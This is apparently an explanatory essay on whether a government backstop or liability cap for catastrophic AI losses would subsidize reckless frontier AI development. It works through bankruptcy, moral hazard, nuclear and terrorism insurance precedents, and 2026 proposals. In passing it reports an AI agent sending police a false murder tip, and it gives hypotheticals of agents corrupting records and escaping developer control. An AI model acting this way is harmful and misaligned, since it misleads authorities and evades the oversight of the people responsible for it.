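# Whether a government backstop for AI losses would subsidize reckless frontier development

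## Who pays for AI losses now, and what a government backstop would change

A government backstop is a promise by the state to pay losses above a stated amount. The United States has made such promises for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and some lawyers, insurers and policy researchers now want one for artificial intelligence. It would cover disasters larger than private insurers will take on, such as an AI system wrecking a payments network or helping someone make a pathogen. It would matter most to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

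Opponents of a backstop call it a subsidy because a developer has less reason to spend money on preventing the worst accidents if the public pays for them. Supporters reply that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer and leave most victims with little, and that taxpayers would end up paying anyway, so the government may as well set terms beforehand. Both arguments depend on who would pay today, which is easiest to see by following a single loss.

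### A $100 billion loss under the present rules

Suppose a frontier developer's model runs as an agent (software that plans and acts with little human supervision) inside tens of thousands of companies. Over a weekend, a faulty update causes the agents to corrupt hospital records, invoices and bank ledgers, doing $100 billion in direct damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses a worst case of about this size and adds that the slump after it could cost several trillion dollars of American output over five years. This example covers only the direct damage, because hardly anyone could win a lawsuit over a slump.

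The victims begin by suing, and in an ordinary negligence case they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Nobody knows how such a case would go, because courts have few precedents on how careful an AI developer must be. The company that built a model and the business that deploys it also both influence its behavior, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Business customers have a further difficulty because developers limit their own liability in their contracts, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. These limits bind only the customers who signed the contracts, so a patient whose records vanished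 could still sue for the full amount.

If the victims win everything they ask for, the developer's insurers pay first, but they do not pay much. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, or 0.3 percent of this loss. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller matter, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic warned in the same October 2026 IPO filing that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

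That leaves the developer's own money, and the richest developers are better able to pay than one might expect. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On paper it could cover the losses, but it has also promised large sums to others. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its total commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the two evidently count differently.

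If the company runs out of money, victims generally cannot collect from its shareholders. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, so someone who put in $10 million loses $10 million whether the damages come to $1 billion or $100 billion.

If the developer files for bankruptcy, lenders with collateral generally come first. People with unpaid damages awards and suppliers whose long-term contracts the company abandons are unsecured creditors, who split what remains in proportion to their claims. Using Anthropic's figures, if victims claimed $100 billion and suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, $131 billion of cash would pay about 24 cents on the dollar, and the victims would collect $24 billion. Suppliers would probably claim far less, since they could rent the same chips to somebody else. If they claimed $44 billion, the victims would collect about $91 billion.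 Neither calculation includes the value of the business itself, which might or might not still be worth a great deal after such losses.

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. A start-up with $2 billion loses the same $2 billion whether it does $5 billion of harm or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Whether a developer is judgment-proof therefore depends on the size of the disaster. Anthropic might be able to pay most of a $100 billion loss, but almost certainly not most of a $1 trillion one. Smaller developers would become judgment-proof at much smaller losses.

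This matters before any accident happens, because the prospect of paying damages can affect both a developer's care level and its activity level. The care level is how much precaution the developer takes in doing a given thing, such as testing a model for another month before release. The activity level is how much of the risky thing it does, such as training two frontier models in a year instead of four. Negligence law mostly affects care, because a developer that took reasonable precautions owes nothing for an accident, however many risky models it trained. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, affects activity as well. When somebody else bears part of the loss, a developer may take less care and do more of the risky activity. Economists call this moral hazard, and the standard example is a driver with full theft cover who stops locking the car.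 Limited liability already produces some moral hazard, even without a government program.

The victims receive whatever the bankruptcy court awards them. Some also have their own insurance, though insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The rest bear the remaining loss themselves unless Congress votes them relief, which it may well do. Trout and colleagues argue that the government cannot credibly promise in advance to stay out, so it is the insurer of last resort whether or not a statute makes it one. Expecting such a rescue creates a form of moral hazard called charity hazard. For example, a family might build on a flood plain because it counts on disaster aid that no law guarantees. So the present rules probably do involve public money, but they don't set the amount, attach conditions to it or charge anyone for it.

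### Capping the bill and paying the victims

People who argue about backstops often confuse a liability cap, which limits by law what an injurer can be made to pay for one event, with a public payment to the people injured. A legislature can enact either without the other, and the results differ a good deal.

Suppose an AI disaster costs $100 billion, and victims could collect at most $40 billion from the developer, including its insurance and whatever they could recover in bankruptcy. If the developer's liability is capped, the cap is $10 billion. Any public payment covers whatever the victims would otherwise lose.

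| Rule | Developer and its insurers bear | Victims bear | Public bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40 billion | $60 billion, less any relief Congress votes later | Nothing by law |
| Cap only | $10 billion | $90 billion, less any relief Congress votes later | Nothing by law |
| Public payment only | $40 billion | Nothing | $60 billion |
| Both | $10 billion | Nothing | $90 billion |

Only the cap changes what the developer pays, and only the public payment changes how much the victims lose (ad hoc relief aside). On this arithmetic, the objection that a backstop relieves developers is really about the cap. Even a cap of $50 billion wouldn't reduce this developer's bill, because bankruptcy already limits it to $40 billion.

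The "public payment only" row assumes that the government pays the victims, takes over their claims, and then collects $40 billion from the developer. A drafter could easily get this wrong. If the victims gave up their claims in exchange for the money and the government did not take them over, the developer would owe nothing even without a cap, which is a better deal than owing $10 billion with one.

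Of the existing schemes, the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents, comes closest to "both" in the table because it limits what reactor operators owe and puts the federal government behind layers of private money. The federal terrorism program provides public payment, though to insurers, and has no general cap for whoever caused the harm. Some state bills on AI lean toward "cap only" because they would make developers harder to sue and give victims nothing in return. An Ohio bill, still in committee in early August 2026 according to CSIS, would create a presumption that a company is not liable for a harm if a licensed private verifier had checked its system against that risk. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the verifier or hiding a danger found later. The bill sets no dollar limit, but an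 injured person who can't overcome the presumption would be in much the same position as under a cap without public payment.

### The proposals on the table

Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposed a government-backed scheme based on Price-Anderson, with its own pricing model and oversight. Two documents from 2026 have since presented the idea to policymakers.

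CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for AI losses that strike thousands of policyholders at once because they all depend on the same model. The developer and its insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million. Next would come an industry pool in the low tens of billions, funded by retrospective assessments, which are bills sent to each company after the accident. Federal money would come last. The retention is the part of the loss that the developer, its insurers and the industry bear before federal money is used, like the first $1,000 of a roof repair that a homeowner pays before her insurer pays anything. With a $20 billion pool, the retention on a $100 billion loss would be $20.5 billion, and the government would face the other $79.5 billion.

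Those figures are best treated as approximate. CSIS credits them to Trout and colleagues, who put the bottom layer of the nuclear scheme at about $500 million, expect AI catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions to strain private markets without exceeding their capacity, and call the proportions of their own AI scheme illustrative. CSIS puts more emphasis on the order of payment, with federal money paying after industry capital and never replacing it.

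CSIS also recommends "staging" the backstop, which in practice means drafting it and waiting. It first wants a national database of AI incidents and a map of which losses businesses cannot insure, arguing that Congress would otherwise legislate without enough information. The statute would then have to define which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. As a warning, the paper cites Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case. A vague trigger in an AI statute could keep victims waiting just as long.

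CSIS adds that if private insurers manage on their own, the backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. That is true of the Treasury's outlays, but the promise could still be worth something to a company that holds it, just as a fire policy is worth something to a homeowner who never files a claim.

Trout and colleagues propose the same broad structure, but with more sources of private money below the government's layer. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and the co-authors include people at large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, not all of whom endorse every claim. Traditional insurers would provide the first cover. Frontier developers would also form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that they own together, giving each a financial stake in the others' conduct. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high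 return but lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs, could add some capacity. The report also suggests residual liability, under which the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt developer cannot. The government would pay only after these layers, and could require security measures, disclosure or premiums in exchange.

Both plans leave unclear how much the developer that caused a disaster would owe. Neither caps its liability, although Price-Anderson, which both use as their model, does. If Congress copied that cap and five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, the developer at fault and its insurers would pay $500 million plus a $4 billion assessment, or $4.5 billion in all. Without the cap, the government and the other four developers could still pursue the developer at fault for the rest of the $40 billion it can pay. Whether to include a cap therefore matters more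 than almost any other term in deciding whether these proposals subsidize reckless development.

It also matters whose policies the government backs. Much of the CSIS paper concerns ordinary businesses that use AI and may soon be unable to insure it, whereas Trout and colleagues discuss cover for frontier developers. A backstop for a hospital's insurer does not help the company that built the hospital's faulty AI agent, as long as the insurer or the government can still sue that company.

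Under the terrorism program, another possible model, insurers pay a deductible based on their premiums, plus a share of the losses above it. The government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must recover some or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial policies. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard. CSIS repeats the warning and prefers the nuclear model, though it still calls for a backstop like the terrorism program in its list of key judgments. For AI, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) would borrow only the program's annual exercise, in which the Treasury describes a disaster and insurers estimate what it would cost them. The exercise would commit no public money to AI losses.

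### The law as of December 2026

American law has no government backstop for AI losses. CSIS observed in September 2026 that the federal government had not taken a position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract. The bills and executive statements that followed mostly concerned making developers pay.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reported. President Trump went further and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, his AI task force told companies to disclose incidents at once and remedy "any and all harm," or face unspecified consequences. These statements don't resolve the legal uncertainties the victims faced at the start, and some lawyers doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong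 enough.

Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). At the end of September, several senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In the table's terms, these proposals would raise the developer's share of the loss up to the limit of its assets, but would do nothing for victims beyond that limit.

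The closest thing to an AI backstop in current law is the terrorism program, which also applies to cyberattacks that the government certifies as acts of terrorism. If a terrorist group used a frontier model to take down the hospitals and banks, and the Treasury secretary certified the attack, federal money could go to the insurers that covered them. The faulty update would not qualify because it was not an attack.

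## The case that a backstop subsidizes reckless development

The case against a backstop is mostly a case against the liability cap that may come with it. Take the developer from the earlier table, which could pay $40 billion toward a $100 billion disaster but would owe only $10 billion under a cap. Critics think that lifting the other $30 billion off the company changes its behavior long before any disaster happens. Their argument has five steps:

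1. The cap removes the worst outcomes from the developer's accounts. However large the disaster, the company's bill stops at $10 billion.
2. Investors then accept a lower return. People who put money into a company that one bad weekend could ruin want compensation for that risk, and the cap shrinks the risk. This makes capital cheaper, which affects activity.
3. More projects go ahead, because some that weren't worth the risk before now are. This is also an effect on activity.
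4. Each dollar of safety work saves the firm less, so it buys less safety work. This is an effect on care.
5. Where developers race, the least careful gain most, because the cap takes the largest expected bills off their hands. This affects care, and it also moves activity toward the companies that take the least of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would earn its developer $250 million before accident costs and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the $100 billion disaster. Without the cap, the developer's expected accident cost is 1 percent of $40 billion, or $400 million, so a sensible board drops the project. With the cap, the expected cost falls to $100 million, and the project has an expected profit of $150 million even though the model is just as dangerous.

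Now suppose a model is profitable enough to go ahead either way, with the same 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and $100 million of extra testing would halve that chance. Without the cap, the testing saves the developer $200 million in expected damages, so it pays for itself. With the cap, it saves only $50 million, so the developer skips it. The testing would have prevented $500 million of expected harm to society.

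The cap could also help this developer race against a more careful rival whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same disaster. It is worth $300 million to the careless company and $30 million to the careful one. If both get it free, or for the same fee, the careless company gains $270 million more and can spend the difference on chips. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that a company that moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety already risks losing ground to rivals that don't, so each cuts corners even if all would prefer to slow down. The company most willing to race is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, as Trout argued in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

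### Why the burden of proof falls on the cap's defenders

The economist Anthony Heyes made much the same argument about nuclear reactors in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (2002), an article in the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. He held that a liability cap relieves operators of accident costs, can encourage too much investment in reactors and weakens the incentive to run them safely. He began with externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. The law professor Gabriel Weil also describes AI risk as an externality in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). In his example, OpenAI sells a product to a customer whose use of it may hurt somebody else, so the price leaves out part of the product's cost.

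A company that has to pay for the harm it does to outsiders has a reason to weigh that harm when deciding how much business to do and how carefully to do it. A liability cap deliberately keeps some of that cost outside the company. Heyes therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a cap to give a positive reason for it, so critics don't have to show that a cap has caused accidents.

He allowed that such a reason could exist. In economics, the theory of the second best implies that removing one market failure can make things worse if it was offsetting another. A defender of a cap can therefore justify it by identifying a second failure that it corrects. One possible example comes from *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a cap for frontier developers partly because AI may benefit many people who never pay the developer for it. If so,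 developers might build too little without some help, which a cap would provide.

But market failures can also push in the same direction, which strengthens the argument for removing one of them. Frontier AI has at least two that push toward too little safety. One is the race between companies, and the other is that rivals capture much of the benefit of any safety research a company pays for, a problem that Trout's 2026 article itself describes. A cap on damages would add to both.

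Heyes also argued that if an industry deserves public support, governments should send it "a big pot of cash" and leave its liability alone. A fixed grant doesn't change how much a company loses from an accident, so the company has the same reason to test its model for another month. Voters could also see how much they were paying, and Heyes evidently doubted that they would approve. His proposal works well against the argument from AI's wider benefits, because support for those benefits need not come as relief from damages.

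### Two defenses of the cap, and Heyes's replies

In 1992 Benjamin Zycher argued that the Price-Anderson Act gave reactor operators no actual subsidy, because no accident had ever led to a payout above the limit. Heyes replied that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Operators likewise benefit from not having to insure the full risk, even when no accident occurs.

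Marvin Fertel, a nuclear industry executive, made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee in 2002. He said the price of electricity already included the cost of Price-Anderson coverage, so the public was not subsidizing anyone. Heyes agreed that customers paid for the coverage operators had to carry, but argued that the subsidy lay in the risk operators didn't have to cover. An AI developer that paid full price for the first $500 million of cover would likewise be subsidized if the law excused it from losses above that amount.

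The other defense is that the industry could not survive without the cap. Vice President Dick Cheney said that if Congress let Price-Anderson lapse, "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants." Heyes thought this might well be true but was no reason to renew the law, since many activities would stop without a subsidy and some of them should. A defender has to show that the activity is worth its full cost, including accidents, and then explain why investors cannot see this or cannot collect enough of the value to profit.

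Trout's 2024 paper makes Cheney's point about AI, warning that without a cap, insurance premiums for catastrophic harm would be prohibitive and would discourage responsible innovation. By Heyes's reasoning, a prohibitive premium might be the right price for a very dangerous product. It might also be too high. The same paper notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, so a developer could face a premium well above the harm it is likely to cause. That would be the kind of market failure Heyes asked for, and a better defense than Cheney's. But it supports cheaper insurance for developers, perhaps from the state, more directly than it supports excusing them from damages.

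### Temporary protection that lasts

Congress presented Price-Anderson as short-term help for an infant industry, one too young to compete but likely to thrive if protected for a while. Heyes called this "perfectly coherent" as an argument for the 1950s and 1960s. Lawmakers expected the act to last ten years, but some 45 years later both houses of Congress voted to renew it, even though many industries with newer technology were by then bearing their own environmental risks.

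Companies build plants that are worth building only with government protection, which gives them a strong reason to lobby to keep it. Heyes took the nuclear industry's spending on lobbying for renewal as a sign that it considered the subsidy large. An expiry date is a weak safeguard because the legislature can extend it.

Trout and colleagues describe the same history as a success. They say Price-Anderson nurtured nuclear power by giving insurers the confidence to enter the market and utilities enough cover to invest, and that it earned the government a modest profit. As Zycher's argument implies, the profit is weak evidence against a subsidy, because the government collected fees during decades without a worst-case accident. Critics can also agree that the support helped the industry grow and still object that it was never withdrawn.

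Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has made the related argument that the norms of AI are too new for existing tort law (the law of suing over injuries) to handle, and he supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium would remove emerging ways of holding developers accountable and put nothing in their place. Frontier developers also don't look like a typical infant industry, given how much money Anthropic raised without a cap on liability.

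### Who makes the argument about AI

The most prominent critic is probably Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On September 15, 2026, he told the House Financial Services Committee that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reported his remarks to CNBC. He said the labs had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government to relieve them of liability. He refused to let the government take responsibility in their place and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked.

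Bessent attacked a liability shield, which excuses a developer from paying, and did not discuss a victims' fund or a reinsurance program. His reasoning applies to a backstop that caps a developer's liability, but not obviously to one in which the government pays victims and then collects from the developer.

Most other criticism has also been about liability shields. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprinted a *Wired* report on an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. The bill would excuse frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage, as long as they did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, and the shield has a second condition, according to PPC Land. A developer that met both conditions would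 in effect have its liability for these disasters capped at zero. Once it had done enough to avoid recklessness, further safety work would save it nothing in damages from the largest disasters, which is the fourth step of the subsidy argument in its most extreme form. Experts told *Fortune* (2026) that the bill was a markedly weak approach to liability for catastrophe and was unlikely to pass.

Among legal scholars, Weil has made the most sustained case for full liability. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier developers to people who blast dynamite or keep a pet tiger, and who are strictly liable for any injuries. LawAI's comments to a California working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), add that liability scales automatically with risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap ones. A $10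 billion cap would stop that scaling, because a developer would pay no more for a $100 billion disaster than for a $10 billion one.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability gained support in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent police a false tip about a murder. Kahn warned that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Trout's 2024 paper proposes combining strict liability with a cap, so not everyone now calling for strict liability opposes a backstop.

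Trout has also conceded the critics' main point. In his 2026 article, he supports a government backstop for truly catastrophic AI risks but warns that badly designed ones "could simply subsidize risk-taking." He and the critics therefore disagree partly about whether Congress would design one well.

Critics of financial bailouts for AI companies often use the word "backstop" for a different policy. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* opposes rescuing companies and investors if their spending on AI never pays off. Those investors would lose their own money because they had too few customers, whereas a loss backstop concerns losses that AI systems cause other people. Guaranteeing data-center loans would encourage companies to build too many data centers, but it would not by itself excuse anyone from paying victims.

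### What has to be true for the argument to work

The cap has to bind, meaning that some disaster could otherwise cost the developer more than the cap. This seems easy to satisfy for AI, since people who want a backstop want it because they expect very large losses. But the developer must also be legally responsible for those losses. If victims could never prove negligence, the developer would owe no damages even without a cap.

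A cap subsidizes a firm only if the firm could have paid more than the cap. A $10 billion cap does nothing for a start-up that has only $2 billion. This complicates the fifth step, because if the most reckless developer is a thinly funded start-up, the cap mostly helps its richer rivals. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes setting the cap well above what developers could pay and requiring them to carry insurance, which could leave them paying more than they would now. Trout also argues that raising a cap far beyond $200 billion would mainly reduce activity and make developers only slightly more careful. Trout sees the lost activity as a drawback, but someone who thinks frontier development is moving too fast would see it as a benefit.

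The argument also assumes that any fee for the cap would not depend on risk. If the government charged the careless developer in the earlier example $300 million and the careful one $30 million, and adjusted the fees as their precautions changed, neither would receive a subsidy. The government would have to judge how careful each company is, however, which is hard. A cruder fee based on company size and the scale of deployment would still restrain activity, as Trout says of crudely priced private insurance in a 2026 article. But it would not encourage care, since a company would pay the same whether or not it ran the extra tests.

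Finally, the argument requires that managers respond to financial incentives and are free to act on them. Heyes thought a profit-maximizing operator would put less effort into preventing catastrophe under a liability cap, although it would still lose a great deal from damage to its own plant and reputation. He also noted that a regulator could stop it from cutting corners. Federal oversight of AI offered less of this protection, since nearly everything the Trump administration had asked of the labs before October 2026 was formally voluntary, according to Kahn.

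Frontier developers, however, may not weigh expected damages at all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that overconfidence is widespread in the industry. Founders who give no thought to a 1 in 100 chance of disaster won't change course because the law has reduced the damages they would owe. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he sped up his work on AI after deciding that it would happen with or without him. Raising or lowering his liability would not obviously have changed that decision.

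## The case that leaving victims unpaid is worse

While critics of a backstop focus on the choices a developer makes before a disaster, its defenders focus on the thousands of people who would still have unpaid claims after the developer's money ran out. They argue that leaving those people unpaid is unjust, that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, that the government will end up paying anyway, and that a disaster would frighten insurers into withdrawing cover when the economy most needed it.

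Defenders disagree about whether to cap liability. Trout wants a cap alongside strict liability, and in a 2024 paper he also proposes making frontier developers the only companies that victims could sue. Price-Anderson caps the whole nuclear industry's liability at about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Other defenders mainly want victims paid, which doesn't by itself justify a cap. One option is a no-fault fund, which compensates people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites a substantial body of scholarship in favor of no-fault compensation for AI, where it can be hard to show what caused a loss or who was responsible.

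### Little, late and unequal compensation

Victims of a bankrupt developer would collect only part of their damages, and only after one court had decided whether the developer was at fault and a bankruptcy court had divided its remaining assets. How much they got would depend partly on luck. A patient injured by Google's AI agent could probably collect in full, while a patient with the same injury from a start-up's agent might get 10% of their damages.

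Congress could vote relief for victims, but it would then need a way to deliver the money. Hillman (2002) described this problem after September 11 in *Terrorism Insurance*, testimony for Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Insurers had reportedly paid many claims quickly, but the administrator of the government's special compensation program was still struggling months later to identify victims and pay them properly. Hillman warned that if insurers stopped covering terrorism, the government would have to build its own claims system after the next attack.

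Defenders of the Price-Anderson Act say it solves much of this in advance. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors with an interest in keeping the law, argued that without it compensation would be less predictable, slower and possibly inadequate. The act provides for emergency payments and brings the claims together in one federal court. Private insurers are prepared to send claims staff and provide immediate financial help, as Trout notes in his 2025 article on regulation by insurance.

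Compensation funds can also be faster and cheaper than lawsuits because they don't have to establish how the damage happened. But they tend to pay flat awards, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), so a surgeon who loses a hand might get the same as a retired person who does. They also lack the publicity of a trial, which matters a great deal to some victims. The same paper describes a fund proposed by a scholar named Pearl for victims of self-driving car crashes. It would pay in full for injuries and deaths, but anyone who accepted the money would give up the right to sue. Participating manufacturers would pay part of a sales tax on the cars and join programs to share data and improve designs.

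One objection is that taxpayers, like the victims, did nothing wrong. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that state-backed schemes risk "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized." The public could end up paying for a bad year even though shareholders had kept the gains from the good ones.

Defenders of a backstop can answer that once the developer's money is gone, somebody innocent must bear the rest of the loss, which was $60 billion in the earlier example. Two million victims would lose an average of $30,000 each, while spreading the loss across roughly 130 million American households would cost each about $460. Shareholders need not gain from public payment if the government then pursues the victims' claims. Most people who think disaster relief is ever justified would probably accept public payment on those terms.

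A cap is harder to defend on these grounds, since it takes money away from victims unless the public makes up the difference. The best argument for a cap is that it could be traded for strict liability. Suppose victims have a 1 in 5 chance of proving that a developer with $40 billion was careless. On average, they would recover $8 billion. Strict liability with a $10 billion cap would give them more, and they wouldn't need to prove carelessness. Critics would ask why Congress couldn't impose strict liability without a cap. Trout argues that a cap is needed to make the risk insurable.

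### Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose

Defenders of a backstop say no developer pays for all the harm it does, because bankruptcy and limited liability already limit what it pays. Without a backstop, that limit still applies and victims bear the rest of the loss. Defenders therefore reject the comparison critics tend to make between a developer protected by a cap and one that pays in full.

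Bankruptcy already limits what any company pays after a large enough disaster, but that only justifies a cap higher than what the company could pay. In his 2025 article, Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. A cap near the nuclear industry's $16.3 billion would spare any of them most of what it could pay. Shareholders and managers also have more reason to avoid bankruptcy than to avoid reaching a cap. A company that reaches its cap pays that amount and carries on, whereas in bankruptcy shareholders can lose their whole investment and managers can lose their jobs.

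Trout combines a high cap with compulsory insurance to meet this objection. A start-up with $2 billion in assets might have to buy $10 billion of cover, so it would pay in advance, through premiums, for some of the harm beyond its own assets. If the insurer charged careful companies less, the start-up would also have a reason to prevent a $10 billion accident that it could otherwise ignore. This should work better for small developers than for large ones. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and he doubts that insurers would add much to the largest developers' ability to pay.

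Weil has proposed another way to deal with the risk that a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer before it paid for the harm, and his plan needs no backstop. Courts would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and did $10 million of damage, a court might order the developer to pay $1 billion because the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would pay while it still had money. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such awards may be unconstitutional, that smaller accidents that reveal the risk of a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would vary widely. Developers might also decide that it was safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Even if Weil's plan worked, it would make a catastrophe less likely but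 would not compensate the victims if one happened anyway.

### The government would probably pay anyway

If the federal government will compensate victims after a disaster regardless of what it says beforehand, developers may already have some free protection. An explicit scheme could charge them for it. It could also require them to cover the first losses with private money, which would reduce what taxpayers stand to lose.

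In his 2025 article, Trout mentions several forms the free protection can take: emergency teams to contain the damage, relief for victims, favorable loans or contracts to help the industry recover, and outright bailouts. Relief for the victims of a bankrupt developer doesn't help its shareholders, who have already lost everything, but a loan that keeps the company in business does. Charity hazard among developers therefore depends largely on whether they expect the government to help them as well as their victims.

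Trout sets two conditions for a government rescue. The disaster must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. He considers the first met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about. He thinks the second is becoming more likely, since administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical.

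Statements by and about OpenAI conflict on whether the government would rescue it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that he expected the government to be "the insurer of last resort," though he did not want it writing AI companies' insurance policies. He later wrote that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail," according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. But when Altman proposed in 2026 that the government take a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, Sebastian Mallaby saw it as a signal that Washington would help the company survive, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why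 Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Most of this discussion concerned a company that runs short of money for business reasons, and a government willing to rescue OpenAI in that case might still refuse to rescue it from the claims of people it had injured.

Trout himself offers the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill as a counterexample. After what he calls a cursory look, he found that the government had given the responsible companies rather little charity. The companies relied on government emergency services and money, but the government may have recovered the cost. The case is only weak evidence about AI, because BP was rich enough to survive an enormous bill and a smaller AI developer might not survive one.

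A disaster could also turn the government against the industry. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 brought a regulatory backlash against American nuclear power, and after Fukushima in 2011 Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout points out that the more one expects such a backlash, the less one should expect a bailout. The government might well both pay the victims and punish the developer. Taxpayers would then bear a large loss, as defenders of a backstop predict, but developers would have had little free protection for the government to charge them for.

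Charging for a backstop has proved difficult. The terrorism program collects money only after an attack, and at essentially flat rates. Under the old nuclear indemnity program, the government set a reactor's fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed figure, as Trout explains in his paper on uninsurable risks. An operator could therefore lower its fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running the reactor more safely. An explicit promise may also be worth more to a developer than the vague expectation it replaces. If a developer thinks it has a 1 in 4 chance of a rescue, a law that guarantees the same rescue makes the protection four times as valuable. Unless the fee covers that increase, the law makes moral hazard worse.

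Defenders can reply that even crude programs have increased the use of private insurance. Trout credits both the nuclear and terrorism programs with doing so, and the government eventually phased out its nuclear indemnity as the industry took on more of the risk. Paying victims by law might also make it easier to let the developer fail, since Congress would no longer have to rescue the company to get its victims paid. That would hold only if the law protected victims but not shareholders.

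### When insurers withdraw after a disaster

The September 11 attacks show how a disaster can lead insurers to withdraw coverage. Before 2001, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no separate charge. Afterward, reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, stopped covering it because they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost. About 70 percent of their annual contracts expired on January 1, 2002, according to *Terrorism Insurance*, a report for Congress (Woodall 2002). Ordinary insurers then tried to stop covering terrorism too. Hillman testified that 45 states had approved a standard exclusion for large attacks by late February. Some property owners went without coverage, and developers delayed or canceled some large projects.

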